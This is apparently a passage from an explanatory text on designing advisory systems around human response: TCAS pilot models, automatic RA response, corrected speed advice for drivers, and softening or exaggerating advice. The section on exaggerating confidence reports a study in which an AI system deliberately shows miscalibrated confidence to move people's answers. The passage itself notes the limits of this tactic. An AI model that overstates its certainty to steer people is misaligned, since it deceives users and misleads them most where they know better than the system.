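The table for a fixed delay works well when pilots behave exactly as assumed, but its rate of near collisions rises by 142% with the linear pilots and by 61% with the quadratic pilots. With linear pilots, the table for the linear model has about half as many near collisions as the fixed-delay table. It performs almost as well when every pilot responds on time, with a rate of 5.9 compared with 5.8, a difference well within the simulation's error. It issues RAs somewhat more often, in 12.9% of encounters compared with 11.5%.

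TCAS has extra rules for unexpected behaviour, but its near-collision rate also more than doubles with the linear pilots. This suggests the rules are a poor substitute for including variable responses in the original calculation.

The simulated pilots are still more cooperative than real ones. Given enough time, they all respond, always at full strength, and none starts by manoeuvring in the wrong direction. Radar data from Europe, however, show many weak responses and some pilots who do not respond. Designers could add states for weak or opposite responses, but the table would grow, and they would need data to set the probabilities. The simulations also leave out sensor noise and give only one aircraft a warning system.

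Response probabilities can also vary between encounters. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, used 80,955 encounters from US radar data to estimate how a pilot's response depends on factors such as the aircraft's vertical speed and the type of advisory. In simulations of dangerous encounters with this model, they found that standard pilot models may underestimate collision risk.

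For example, suppose pilots respond to 80% of RAs in ordinary encounters and 40% in a more dangerous type, which makes up a quarter of the total. The average response rate is 70%. A simulation that uses this average everywhere will model pilots as ignoring 30% of RAs in the dangerous encounters, when they ignore 60%.

### Several advisories at once

Extra advice can make an aircraft less safe if it distracts the pilot from better advice. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) studied whether a system for helicopters and air taxis should advise pilots to change speed as well as to turn, climb or descend.

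The pilot is assumed to have a 10% chance of ignoring all the active advisories, however many there are, and to decide about each one independently. With two advisories, the chance of ignoring any given one is √0.1, or 32%. With three, it is the cube root of 0.1, or 46%. Adding a third advisory therefore raises the chance that the pilot ignores both the turn and the vertical advice from 10% to about 22%.

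If the pilot follows all the advice, adding speed advice lowers the probability of a near collision from 1.68 to 1.41 per 100,000 encounters. With the assumed partial response, adding it raises the probability by 44%, from 33.1 to 47.7 per 100,000. Nearly all the increase comes from pilots who follow only the speed advice, which is far less effective than a turn, climb or descent.

The result depends on the assumption that each new advisory draws attention away from the others, which Katz and colleagues did not measure with pilots. If pilots remained just as likely to follow the turn and vertical advice, the speed advice would help. Katz and colleagues accept that speed advice could improve safety if the aircraft responded automatically.

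### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus has developed a function that lets the autopilot fly RAs, and presents it as a way to help crews follow them correctly. The European air traffic research programme SESAR studied whether all aircraft with TCAS should have such a function. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* found significant benefits in simulations if the autopilot responded within four seconds. The benefits remained when only half the aircraft had the function and when some crews refused the advice.

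The autopilot does not have to manoeuvre sharply. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* sets out three acceptable minimum responses:

| Longest delay | Lowest acceleration | Height A would gain in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.15g | 485 feet |
| 4 seconds | 0.20g | 477 feet |
| 5 seconds | 0.30g | 468 feet |

All three give slightly more height than the 461 feet from the standard pilot response. A five-second delay with 0.25g acceleration did not qualify, although TCAS assumes that response to a first RA. This is probably because the simulated autopilot responded the same way to every RA, while the standard pilot responds faster to a strengthened or reversed one.

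The crew can disengage the automatic response during a resolution advisory (RA) but cannot disable it in advance while leaving RAs on. If they do not intend to follow RAs, they must switch TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic alerts. SESAR considers this safer, because otherwise the other aircraft's TCAS may coordinate its advice with an RA that nobody will follow. The autopilot climbs or descends 200 feet per minute faster than advised, which keeps the needle clearly in the green area of the display and makes the response easier to monitor.

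The function makes the aircraft follow the RA unless the crew switches off the response, so the aircraft still responds if a pilot freezes or misreads the display. In their test of partial compliance, the SESAR researchers had 20% of crews switch it off, assuming that crews would refuse as often as they do when flying manually. They regard this assumption as cautious because refusing now takes a deliberate action.

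The case against flying RAs automatically is that crews sometimes have good reason to refuse them. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US RAs occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. US crews may decline an RA if they can clearly see the other aircraft and keep a safe distance, or if they believe following it would endanger the flight. An autopilot that follows every RA would make unnecessary manoeuvres in some of these cases unless the crew intervened. The SESAR results also come from models, so they do not show how quickly a real crew would notice and stop a harmful manoeuvre.

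A faster response may reduce the number of unnecessary resolution advisories (RAs). TCAS must warn early because it allows pilots five seconds to react. SESAR simulated an autopilot that responded after two seconds, with the first RA coming three seconds later than usual. This made the RAs more compatible with air traffic control and more acceptable to pilots, and SESAR called the approach promising.

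### What carries over to less urgent advice

Treating delay as random should work in any process where the system can observe the response before it has to advise again. A plant operator might take one minute or ten to change a setpoint. The system can estimate from the valve position whether they have started, and choose its next advice accordingly. When a system advises several operators at once, designers also need to check what happens if only one of them follows the advice, because each action may be safe only in combination with the others.

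Other parts depend on the short timescale. A pilot's trust in TCAS is unlikely to change much in 25 seconds, so the designers can use fixed response probabilities during an encounter. A plant controller, however, may stop following advice that reverses twice every shift. Two pilots both want to avoid a collision, but a shop manager who rejects an order may be trying to save work that the system does not count, in which case strengthening the advice would be the wrong response.

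The argument for automatic action is also weaker when a delay does little harm. Refusing to repair the worn machine in the earlier example costs only about half a week's earnings, and the operator can follow the same advice a week later, which leaves time to ask why they refused.

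## Correcting continuous advice for offset, delay and wavering

A driver who follows speed advice gets a new value every few seconds for the whole trip, so the system can measure how the driver responded to one value before it chooses the next. One use of such advice is to damp stop-and-go waves. These form in dense traffic when one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels back until cars have to stop. A field experiment with one automated car on a circular track showed that a single car driven steadily can absorb the wave. In 2024, Hasan and colleagues tried to get the same effect from one human driver with a speed display, on the forty-car ring road described earlier.

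### How long to hold the advice

An automated car can take a new speed command ten times a second, but a person cannot. Sridhar and Wu (2021) therefore proposed piecewise-constant advice, in which the system computes a speed, displays it for a fixed hold time and then computes the next one. Hasan and colleagues' version uses the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them to pick a speed between 0 and 35 m/s, which it holds for 5, 7 or 10 seconds. It learns which speed to pick by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning).

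*Temporal Transfer Learning for Traffic Optimization with Coarse-Grained Advisory Autonomy* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that Sridhar and Wu could extend the hold time to 24 seconds on a simulated ring road without losing performance. Cho and colleagues tried hold times from 0.1 to 40 seconds. Training directly for each hold time gave erratic results, so they trained at a few hold times and reused those policies at the others. Their simulated drivers followed the advice exactly. The paper cites later work by Kim, Cho and Wu (2025), which found that delays and speed errors make such advice much less effective unless the designer allows for them.

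Li, Dong and Wu (2023) found a much shorter limit in *Integrated Analysis of Coarse-Grained Guidance for Traffic Flow Stability*. With twenty cars on a 400-metre ring, a controller designed for continuous updates still stabilised the traffic when it held each acceleration command for 1.59 seconds, but not when it held each for 2.29 seconds. The two limits are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues required traffic to settle after every disturbance they tried, while Sridhar and Wu looked at average speed. Even so, few drivers could respond to new advice within 1.59 seconds, so a designer cannot simply take a controller made for an automated car and update it less often.

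Li and colleagues also prove that the hold time they can guarantee to be stable gets shorter as the driver's longest delay increases. If the driver follows each instruction with an error of up to some fixed size, the traffic keeps fluctuating within a limited range.

### A simulated driver who is late, offset and unsteady

Hasan and colleagues trained their system on simulated drivers who respond to advice as follows:

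speed = advice from σ seconds ago + m + noise

The delay σ is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds, each equally likely. The offset m ranges from −7.5 to +7.5 m/s in increments of 2.5 m/s. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The paper's formula subtracts σ from a time that elsewhere counts simulation steps of 0.1 seconds, so a reproduction of the model should use delays of 20 to 60 steps. With delays of 2 to 6 steps, the driver would react in only 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

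With these delays, a driver spends on average only 24% of a 5-second hold following the current advice, and the rest following the previous advice. The share is 43% for a 7-second hold and 60% for a 10-second hold. The car then takes another four seconds to speed up by 4 m/s at 1 m/s², the maximum acceleration in Cho and colleagues' simulations.

Real drivers probably don't waver like independent random noise, though such noise is convenient to simulate. *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* (2026) suggests that drivers may correct their speed only when it is too far from the one they want. Their speed would drift slowly between corrections, and a system that measured it at only one moment could misclassify the drift as an offset.

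### Adding a correction to the base advice

Hasan and colleagues kept the piecewise-constant policy as a base and trained a second policy, called a residual policy, to add a correction:

displayed advice = base advice + correction

The residual policy adds a correction to the base policy's advice, a whole number of metres per second between −10 and +10. Training a complete new policy with simulated drivers was unstable, because early versions caused crashes, and took days longer. However, the residual policy inherits the base policy's faults, including sudden jumps in the advice.

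The two policies also learn from different rewards. The base policy is rewarded for the guided car's own speed, so it learns to tailgate. The new reward is meant to favour a high average speed for all cars, small gaps and small changes in advice. The gap term looks doubtful because the gaps on a closed single-lane ring always add up to the same total, so no policy can change their average. The formula for the advice term, as printed, rewards large changes, but this is probably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.

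The plain version of the correction uses the car's speed, the traffic ahead and the current base advice, but not the advice it last displayed. It can raise the advice for a slow driver whatever the reason for the low speed. However, suppose two cars are travelling at 8.65 m/s in the same traffic, and one driver follows the advice exactly while the other stays 2.5 m/s below it. The drivers need different advice, but the system receives the same inputs for both.

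A personalised version tries to infer what kind of driver it is dealing with:

1. One neural network, the encoder, reads a stretch of driving and compresses it into two numbers.
2. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the stretch of driving from those two numbers.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction more accurate, using a set of 100,000 simulated drives.
4. On the road, the encoder passes its two numbers to the correction policy.

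Hasan and colleagues trained one pair of networks to capture delay and another to capture offset. Nobody has to label the drivers as slow or late, because similar drives produce similar numbers.

A driver's traits do not always show in the driving. A delay is invisible while the advice stays the same, and a driver who wants to go 5 m/s faster than advised cannot do so behind another car. The encoder also receives only the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap. Because it does not receive the advice, it can recognise an offset only by learning what the base policy usually recommends in similar traffic. Those usual recommendations become a poor guide once the system starts correcting the advice.

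In *Modeling Driver Behavior in Speed Advisory Systems*, Ozkan, Chrstos and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 people driving a simulated 7.4 km city route with speed advice. Their model predicts a car's next speed from its current speed, its driving force and the advised speed. They then updated the model every second, giving older observations less weight, so that one from ten updates ago counts about a third as much as a new one. One driver seemed to stop paying attention to the advice for almost two minutes, and the updated model predicted that stretch much better than the fixed one. This was a single stretch of driving, and the researchers did not use the predictions to change the advice.

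Ma and colleagues' algorithm uses records of what drivers did after each of several recommendations in one traffic situation, rather than a model of delay or offset. It repeatedly picks the recommendation that could still turn out best, samples past responses to it and updates its estimate of the resulting loss. With records from the driver who stays 2.5 m/s below the advice, such a method could learn that displaying 11.15 m/s works better than displaying 8.65 m/s. To protect drivers' privacy, the algorithm receives only records with random noise added, and it corrects for the average effect of that noise.

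If the designer knows how often drivers depart from the advice, the algorithm can rule out some recommendations before it looks at any records. Suppose drivers depart from it at most 10% of the time and every loss lies between 0 and 100. A recommendation with a loss of 10 when followed has an average loss of at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. One with a loss of 30 when followed has an average loss of at least 0.9 × 30 = 27, so it cannot be the best. This does not help with a driver who has a steady offset, because that driver almost never does exactly what is advised. Ma and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated responses and assumed that drivers' responses do not change over time.

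### What the corrections achieved

In simulation, the corrections mainly helped drivers who went slower than advised. The table shows the guided car's average speed in m/s with a 10-second hold.

| Driver's offset | Uncorrected advice | Plain correction | Correction with inferred traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.5 | 1.29 | 5.63 | 6.59 |
| −5 | 3.67 | 7.90 | 7.86 |
| −2.5 | 5.76 | 7.95 | 7.97 |
| 0 | 7.65 | 7.91 | 7.93 |
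| +2.5 | 8.11 | 7.95 | 7.96 |
| +5 | 8.07 | 8.05 | 8.02 |
| +7.5 | 7.98 | 8.00 | 8.01 |

Drivers who want to exceed the advice do about equally well with or without a correction, because the car in front holds them back.

Hasan and colleagues then tested the same policies on 16 people in a driving simulator. Each person drove nine trials, one for each combination of policy and hold time. The score is the guided car's average speed minus the base-10 logarithm of the standard deviation of its speed, so faster and steadier driving scores higher.

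| Hold time | Uncorrected advice | Plain correction | Correction with inferred traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5.99 | 7.03 (+17%) | 6.23 (+4%) |
| 7 seconds | 5.34 | 6.56 (+23%) | 6.46 (+21%) |
| 10 seconds | 4.82 | 6.62 (+37%) | 6.79 (+41%) |

The paper reports improvements of 17% to 40%, but this range omits the 4% improvement for inferred traits with the five-second hold. Inferred traits beat the plain correction only with the 10-second hold, and a lead of 0.17 among 16 people could easily be due to chance. In simulation, even a policy that received the driver's true delay and offset did no better overall than the plain correction. The evidence for trait inference is therefore weak, although inference helped the simulated drivers with the largest negative offset when the hold was 10 seconds.

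The score mostly measures speed, since halving the standard deviation adds only 0.3. In simulation, the plain correction made the guided car's speed vary more at all three hold times. That is a poor result for a system meant to smooth traffic, although the car went faster.

The uncorrected policy was also a weak baseline. In simulation, it scored 6.00 with a 10-second hold, while a display that always showed 8.65 m/s scored 6.50. No participant drove with a constant speed on the display, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a simple sign would have achieved. The researchers asked participants to try their best to follow the advice unless it was unsafe, which ordinary drivers might not do. They also repeated any trial that ended in a collision, about 14 in total, so the scores leave out some of the worst drives.

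### Jumps that drivers will not follow

The uncorrected advice sometimes changed by more than 20 m/s (about 50 mph) from one hold to the next. At 1 m/s², a 20 m/s change takes 20 seconds, twice the longest hold, so the driver would get new advice before reaching the speed previously advised. The corrected advice changed less, mostly by under 10 m/s. Participants found changes of up to about 4 m/s easy enough to follow, but larger ones made them want to ignore the advice.

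*Lessons in Cooperation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with the same drivers. One described advice that bounced between about 15 and 60 mph. The driver worked out that this kept the car at a speed in between, and asked why the system did not just show that speed. The driver also once deliberately ignored a recommendation, expecting from earlier trials that the advice would soon change again.

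Participants preferred the 10-second hold. Their average workload score was above 10 with a 5-second hold and between 6 and 7 with a 10-second hold, whichever policy they used. With shorter holds, they complained that the advice changed as soon as they reached the advised speed.

All 16 drivers were uncomfortable with advice that seemed too fast and chose to ignore it. This is a problem for any system that corrects a slow driver by displaying a higher speed. One inexperienced driver, who had almost crashed in an early trial, ignored all advice above 20 mph. Raising the displayed speed above that would not make this driver go faster, though it would work on the simulated driver with a fixed offset.

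### How strongly to correct

The danger of correcting too strongly is easier to see with a simpler rule than the learned one. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the driver study. At each update, the system adds k times the remaining error to the advice, where the error e is the wanted speed minus the actual speed. The driver has a fixed offset and otherwise does what the display shows. If the effect of a change in advice appears d updates late, the error follows

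e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−d)

When d = 0, the driver has fully responded by the next update, and each update multiplies the error by 1 − k. Setting k to 1 removes the error in one update. If k is between 1 and 2, the speed overshoots but still settles. If k is above 2, the swings grow.

Now suppose the driver responds one update late (d = 1). The target speed is 60 km/h, and the driver stays 10 km/h below the displayed speed. The table gives the car's speed at each update, starting when the system first corrects the advice.

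| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 55 | 56.9 | 58.1 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| k = 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 60 | 59.4 |
| k = 1 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| k = 1.2 | 50 | 50 | 62 | 74 | 71.6 | 54.8 | 40.9 | 47.1 | 70.1 |

With k = 1, the system measures a shortfall of 10 and raises the advice from 60 to 70, which is correct. At the next update the driver has not yet responded, so the system adds another 10. By the time the driver reaches 60, the display shows 80. The advice then swings between 60 and 80 indefinitely, and the driver's speed between 50 and 70. An observer might call the driver erratic, although the driver responds to the advice in the same way throughout.

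In general, the error shrinks to zero only if k is positive and below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). To avoid any overshoot, k must be even lower.

| Updates late (d) | Error dies out for k below | Largest k without overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Updating more often can therefore make the correction slower. If the driver takes 6 seconds to respond, a 10-second hold gives d = 0, and the system can remove the whole error with a single change. A 5-second hold gives d = 1, and even with k = 0.25, the largest value that avoids overshoot, the car takes 35 seconds to come within 1 km/h of the target speed.

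The limits also depend on how much the driver changes speed when the advice changes. If the driver overreacts, changing speed by 1.5 km/h for each 1 km/h change on the display, the effective k is 1.5 times the chosen value. A chosen k of 0.8 would then be unstable at d = 1.

Wavering is another reason to choose a lower k. A system that corrects every deviation will respond to wavering that would have passed by itself. If the driver's wavering is independent from one update to the next and d = 0, the corrections multiply the standard deviation of the speed by √(2/(2 − k)), an increase of 41% for k = 1 and 15% for k = 0.5. To reduce this effect, the system can ignore small errors and average the speed over the later part of each hold, after the driver has had time to respond. Hasan and colleagues' display showed drivers a green band extending 1 m/s either side of the advice, and a correction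 could ignore errors within the same band.

### When the driver does not respond at all

The same rule fails in a different way if the driver ignores the display. Suppose the driver stays at 50 km/h whatever the advice. The error is always 10 km/h, so with k = 0.25 the system adds 2.5 km/h at every update. With an update every five seconds, the display goes from 60 to 120 km/h in two minutes. If the driver then goes back to driving 10 km/h below the advice, the car will speed up to 110 km/h. The display would climb in the same way if the driver were willing to follow the advice but stuck behind a lorry.

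If the system limits only the speed it displays, its internal total can keep growing, which control engineers call integral windup. Suppose the display stops at 75 km/h but the total reaches 120. When the driver starts following the advice again, the car goes at 65 km/h, which is 5 too fast. The system now subtracts 1.25 at each update and needs 36 updates, or three minutes, before the total falls to 75 and the displayed speed begins to drop. The usual remedy is to stop adding to the total once the advice reaches its limit.

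Hasan and colleagues' correction cannot build up in this way, because the policy chooses a new one at each update and keeps it within 10 m/s of the base advice. Their overall limit is loose, however, as the display can show up to 35 m/s (126 km/h) on a road where the best speed is 31 km/h. They had also tried policies capped at 10 m/s, which worked in simulation but failed with human drivers in a pilot study, partly because the policies could not suggest higher speeds.

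### Choosing the settings

The hold time should cover the driver's usual delay plus the time needed to reach the new speed. With a 6-second delay and a change of 4 m/s at 1 m/s², that comes to 10 seconds, the hold that participants preferred. The system should still be able to lower the advised speed before the hold ends if the car in front brakes. Some drivers in the interviews found unchanging advice dangerous because the advised speed did not drop as they approached another car.

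To set the strength of the correction, k, the designer needs the longest likely delay, which can be estimated from a log of advice and speed. A k of about 0.5 is a reasonable start if drivers respond before the next update, and 0.25 if they may take one update longer. With k = 0.25, the error dies out even if the response comes five updates late. The same arithmetic applies to slower processes. If a plant controller takes 18 minutes to act on a new setpoint and the system updates its advice every five minutes, the response is three updates late and k must be below about 0.45 for the error to die out.

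The advice needs three caps. The first limits the total correction to the largest offset the designer wants to correct. The second limits each change to about 4 m/s, if the drivers in this study are typical. The third limits the displayed speed to one that would be safe and legal if followed exactly, because a driver with a steady offset may one day follow the advice exactly or hand the car to someone else. These caps will leave some drivers below the target speed, but that is better than showing other drivers a dangerous one.

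The system should also stop correcting if the driver's speed has not changed after two or three changes in the advice. It should then return gradually to the base advice and try a small correction later. It should do the same when traffic blocks the car, and reset the correction to zero when a new driver takes over.

A driver who returns to the same speed whatever the display shows may also have a good reason. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested an automated speed control that learned from drivers' interventions. Whenever a driver changed the car's speed, the system moved its speed plan for that stretch of road towards what the driver had done. In a simulator study with 43 people, drivers intervened less often and were more satisfied with the adaptive version. An advisory system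 could adjust its target speed in the same way, but if the target exists to help other traffic, as it does on the ring road, lowering it for a slow driver would slow everyone behind.

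## Deciding whether to soften, exaggerate or simplify advice

A system that advises a driver every few seconds can undo an adjustment that was too large. But a warehouse worker gets one box size per order and a shop manager gets one quantity per product, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether to recommend the best action or something else. If operators are likely to discount the best action, the designer can soften the advice by recommending a weaker action that they will accept. The designer can also exaggerate the advice so that a partial response produces the intended action, or simplify it by replacing case-by-case advice with one rule that is easy to learn.

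### Softening: larger boxes at Alibaba

Packing software usually tries to leave as little empty space in the box as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some departures were improvements, as with the foldable items mentioned earlier. In other cases, workers were unwilling or unable to pack the order exactly as instructed. Miller (2020) gives examples of such cases in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, namely orders with many items or unusual shapes.

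The researchers used machine learning to predict when workers would switch to a larger box. The new algorithm recommended a larger box from the start for targeted orders, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe as those with more than a 50% chance of an override. In the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned orders to the new or the original algorithm.

Workers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of the targeted packages with the original algorithm and 23.8% with the new one. This is the 19.3% relative fall in non-adherence mentioned earlier, and the 4.5% fall in packing time is for the same packages. If a package takes a minute to pack, the new algorithm saves 2.7 seconds, so the change saves money only if the extra cardboard costs less than 2.7 seconds of a worker's time. Miller reports that the method could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, although the boxes may cost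 more.

The 29.5% is low for orders predicted to have more than a 50% chance of an override. It counts only switches to larger boxes, but the model's predictions were probably also too high. For about seven in ten of the orders that the new algorithm softened, workers would have used the recommended size or a smaller one. A designer who copies the method should first check how often operators override the advice that the model marks as risky.

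A rise in adherence does not by itself show that softening worked. If a manager always orders 12 units when the system recommends 20, the system can reach perfect adherence by recommending 12, but the manager's order will stay the same. Alibaba did gain from higher adherence, because a worker who rejects a box loses time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call Alibaba's change ad hoc, and they too aim for better results rather than higher adherence itself.

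McLaughlin and Sinchaisri set out when a system should recommend a worse action because operators are more likely to accept it. In the earlier dose example, the large change gains 10 and the small one gains 6, so softening has the higher expected gain only when the doctor accepts the large change less than 60% as often as the small one. The calculation has to use the chances of acceptance in each case, because the system gives up 4 each time it offers the small change to a doctor who would have accepted the large one.

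### Simplifying: one rule at a time

Some good strategies are easy to state but hard to discover. Experienced doctors, for example, have learned to order lab tests early in a patient's visit to avoid delays. A new doctor may take a long time to work this out, because many other things also affect how long a visit takes.

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, developed a method for finding such rules in records of people's work. Each rule, or tip, has the form "if this condition holds, take that action". The method has three main steps:

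1. Train a neural network by reinforcement learning until it does the task very well.
2. Use the records to estimate what people do in each situation.
3. For each possible tip, estimate how well people would do if they followed it and otherwise kept their habits, then choose the best tip.

Because people keep their other habits, the third step should reject a tip that leads them into a situation they handle badly. In the earlier five-state example, the tip "from State 1, go to State 2" would reduce the return from 0.50 to 0.05, because the operator habitually goes from State 2 to the worthless State 5. But the records mostly cover situations that people reached without the tip, so Bastani and colleagues have to approximate this step. A designer should therefore still try the chosen tip on a few people.

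The method also accounts for how much each mistake costs. Suppose an operator makes one mistake 40 times a week, costing €2 each time, and another three times a week, costing €100 each time. A tip that corrects the first saves up to €80 a week, while one that corrects the second saves up to €300, so the second tip is better even though it corrects a less frequent mistake.

Bastani and colleagues tested their tips on participants who managed a virtual kitchen, assigning the steps of food orders to three workers with different skills and trying to finish as quickly as possible. They had to decide, for instance, whether to give a worker a slow task now or leave them idle until a more suitable one came up. In the normal version, participants played the same game three times. In the other, one of the workers, the chef, left after two rounds, and participants had to unlearn their old strategy over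 the next four.

People who saw the algorithm's tip did substantially better than those who saw no tip or one chosen by a simpler method. They also improved in ways the tip did not cover, apparently because they came to understand why it worked. Separate instructions for each task might not have given them that understanding.

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri describe the choice between exact instructions and broad guidance as a trade-off over time. People may comply more readily with exact instructions, but then be unable to decide well when the system is unavailable. They may follow broad guidance less closely at first, but can apply what they learn in new situations. Broad guidance is therefore more useful to an operator who will have to take over during a failure than to one who will always have the system.

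The method assumes that people adopt the tip, although Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that adoption varies and is difficult to predict. If operators follow the €80 tip 90% of the time and the €300 tip only 20% of the time, the tips save an average of €72 and €60, so the €80 tip is better. The designer could estimate adoption rates by running a small trial of the best few tips.

### Exaggerating a number

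Suppose every operator would choose a value of 10 without advice, and the best value is 20. If they all move half the distance from 10 to the advice, advice of 20 gets them only to 15, and the system has to say 30 to get them to 20. In general, if an operator covers a share w of the distance, the advice that brings them to the best value is

advice = starting value + (best value − starting value) / w

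This share is called the weight on advice, and it usually differs between people. Suppose half the operators still go halfway and the other half follow the advice exactly. If the system recommends 30, the first group ends at 20 and the second at 30.

The best compromise depends on the cost of missing the target. If the cost grows with the square of the error, the system should say 22, which takes the first group to 16 and the second to 22. With x as the distance from 10 to the advice, the average squared error is

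½(0.5x − 10)² + ½(x − 10)²

This is smallest when x = 12. The table gives the average squared error for this group and three others.

| How operators respond | System says 15 | System says 20 | System says 22 | System says 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All go halfway | 56.3 | 25 | 16 | 0 |
| Half go halfway, half follow exactly | 40.6 | 12.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Half ignore the advice, half follow exactly | 62.5 | 50 | 52 | 100 |
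| Half follow exactly, half stay at 10 if the advice is above 15 | 25 | 50 | 52 | 100 |

When the system recommends 20, the average operator ends at 15 in three of the four groups, but the best advice differs among them. The designer should exaggerate the advice if every operator moves only halfway toward it, leave it unchanged if half the operators ignore all advice, and soften it if half refuse large changes. The designer therefore needs to know how individual operators respond to advice of different sizes.

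For the first three groups, the best distance to advise is the true distance multiplied by the average of w and divided by the average of w². With weights of 0.5 and 1, that is 10 × 0.75/0.625 = 12. If every weight is between 0 and 1, the multiplier is at least 1 and at most 1 divided by the average weight. A designer who divides by the average weight will therefore exaggerate too much whenever people's weights differ.

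In the mixed group, even the best exaggeration also gains little. Saying 22 instead of 20 reduces the average squared error from 12.5 to 10, while saying 30 raises it to 50. If the designer is unsure of the weights, saying 20 is the safer choice. The case for 20 is stronger when overshooting is especially dangerous, as with a drug dose, because squared error counts overshoots and shortfalls equally and so understates the harm of exaggerating.

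A system that knows how much weight each operator gives its advice could recommend a quantity of 30 to one and 20 to another. Repeated speed advice makes this kind of tailoring possible, since the system can observe how a driver responds. But two shop managers who compare their recommendations will wonder why they got different quantities for the same product.

### Exaggerating confidence

A system can also keep its recommendation unchanged but overstate its confidence. A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the system's accuracy, so that advice shown with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether people do better when the figure is deliberately wrong.

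Their participants chose between two possible answers to questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level based on census data. They marked each answer on a sliding scale, farther from the middle if they were more confident. They then saw the advice as a second mark and could move their own. They earned more for confidence in right answers and less for confidence in wrong ones.

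In the first stage, people changed their answers about half the time. The researchers used these responses to train a model of whether a person would react to the advice and by how much. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make the model's final answers most accurate. The adjustment works on the log-odds of the confidence figure:

displayed log-odds = α × true log-odds + β

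The rule changes the confidence shown but never which answer the system recommends. With α and β both set to 1, for example, the display shows 60% confidence as 80% and 80% as 92%, and never shows less than 73%. The researchers' search settled on a large β, which they take to mean that people get little use from advice until its confidence reaches a certain level.

Exaggerating a system's confidence can improve accuracy when people are overconfident. As a simplified example, suppose people are 75% sure of their answers to a set of questions but right only 56% of the time. They adopt advice only if its displayed confidence is more than ten percentage points above their own. The system is right 80% of the time. If it displays 80%, everyone keeps their own answer, but if it displays 86%, everyone switches and accuracy rises from 56% to 80%. For people who undervalue their own good judgment,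 understating the system's confidence could work best.

The researchers then recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy and confidence in nearly all the tasks. In their UK follow-up, with 50 people per task, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. Across both countries, the gain in accuracy was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

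Conditions favoured exaggeration, however, because the advice was more accurate than unaided people in all four tasks, by 26 percentage points for paintings and about 5 for sarcasm. Pushing people towards more accurate advice will usually help, but exaggeration would do harm where operators know more than the system. The researchers' model predicts that people are most likely to change their answers when the advice is wrong but presented with confidence, and exaggeration makes wrong advice look more confident too.

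Part of the exaggeration may also have corrected for advice that seemed less certain than it should have. The "AI" advice was actually an average of earlier participants' answers, and averaging answers that disagree pulls the result towards the middle of the scale. In the first stage, the researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. If they gave the same figure in the second stage, they understated the advice's accuracy for paintings, which was 90%. Showing more confidence would then have moved participants' answers closer to the truth.

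### Operators who always go halfway

Exaggeration is especially risky when operators sometimes know something that the system does not. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weight for every product, so they gave the algorithm too much weight when they had valuable information of their own and too little when they did not. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

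In a hypothetical example, a manager gives the advice for each of two products a weight of 0.5. One is an ordinary product that the manager underestimates. The manager knows that the other will be on promotion next week, but the system has no data on the promotion.

| | Ordinary product | Promoted product |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 100 | 140 |
| System's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's first forecast | 80 | 140 |
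| Final forecast after plain advice | 90 | 120 |
| Exaggerated advice | 120 | 60 |
| Final forecast after exaggerated advice | 100 | 100 |

The system exaggerates its advice so that the manager ends at 100 for both products. This removes an error of 10 for the ordinary product but raises the error for the promoted product from 20 to 40. The correction is largest where the manager's figure differs most from the system's, and sometimes they differ because the manager is right.

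Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people could learn to use their own information better. Showing participants which information the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked. In another experiment, encouraging people to stop averaging and adjust the algorithm's prediction only for information it lacked reduced error by 34%. A manager in the example who did this perfectly would leave the first forecast at 100 and add 40 to the second, so both would be right.

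*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what only they know, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. This is probably because a manager who only has to estimate the effect of a promotion, for example, cannot add errors about ordinary demand.

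### What happens when operators notice

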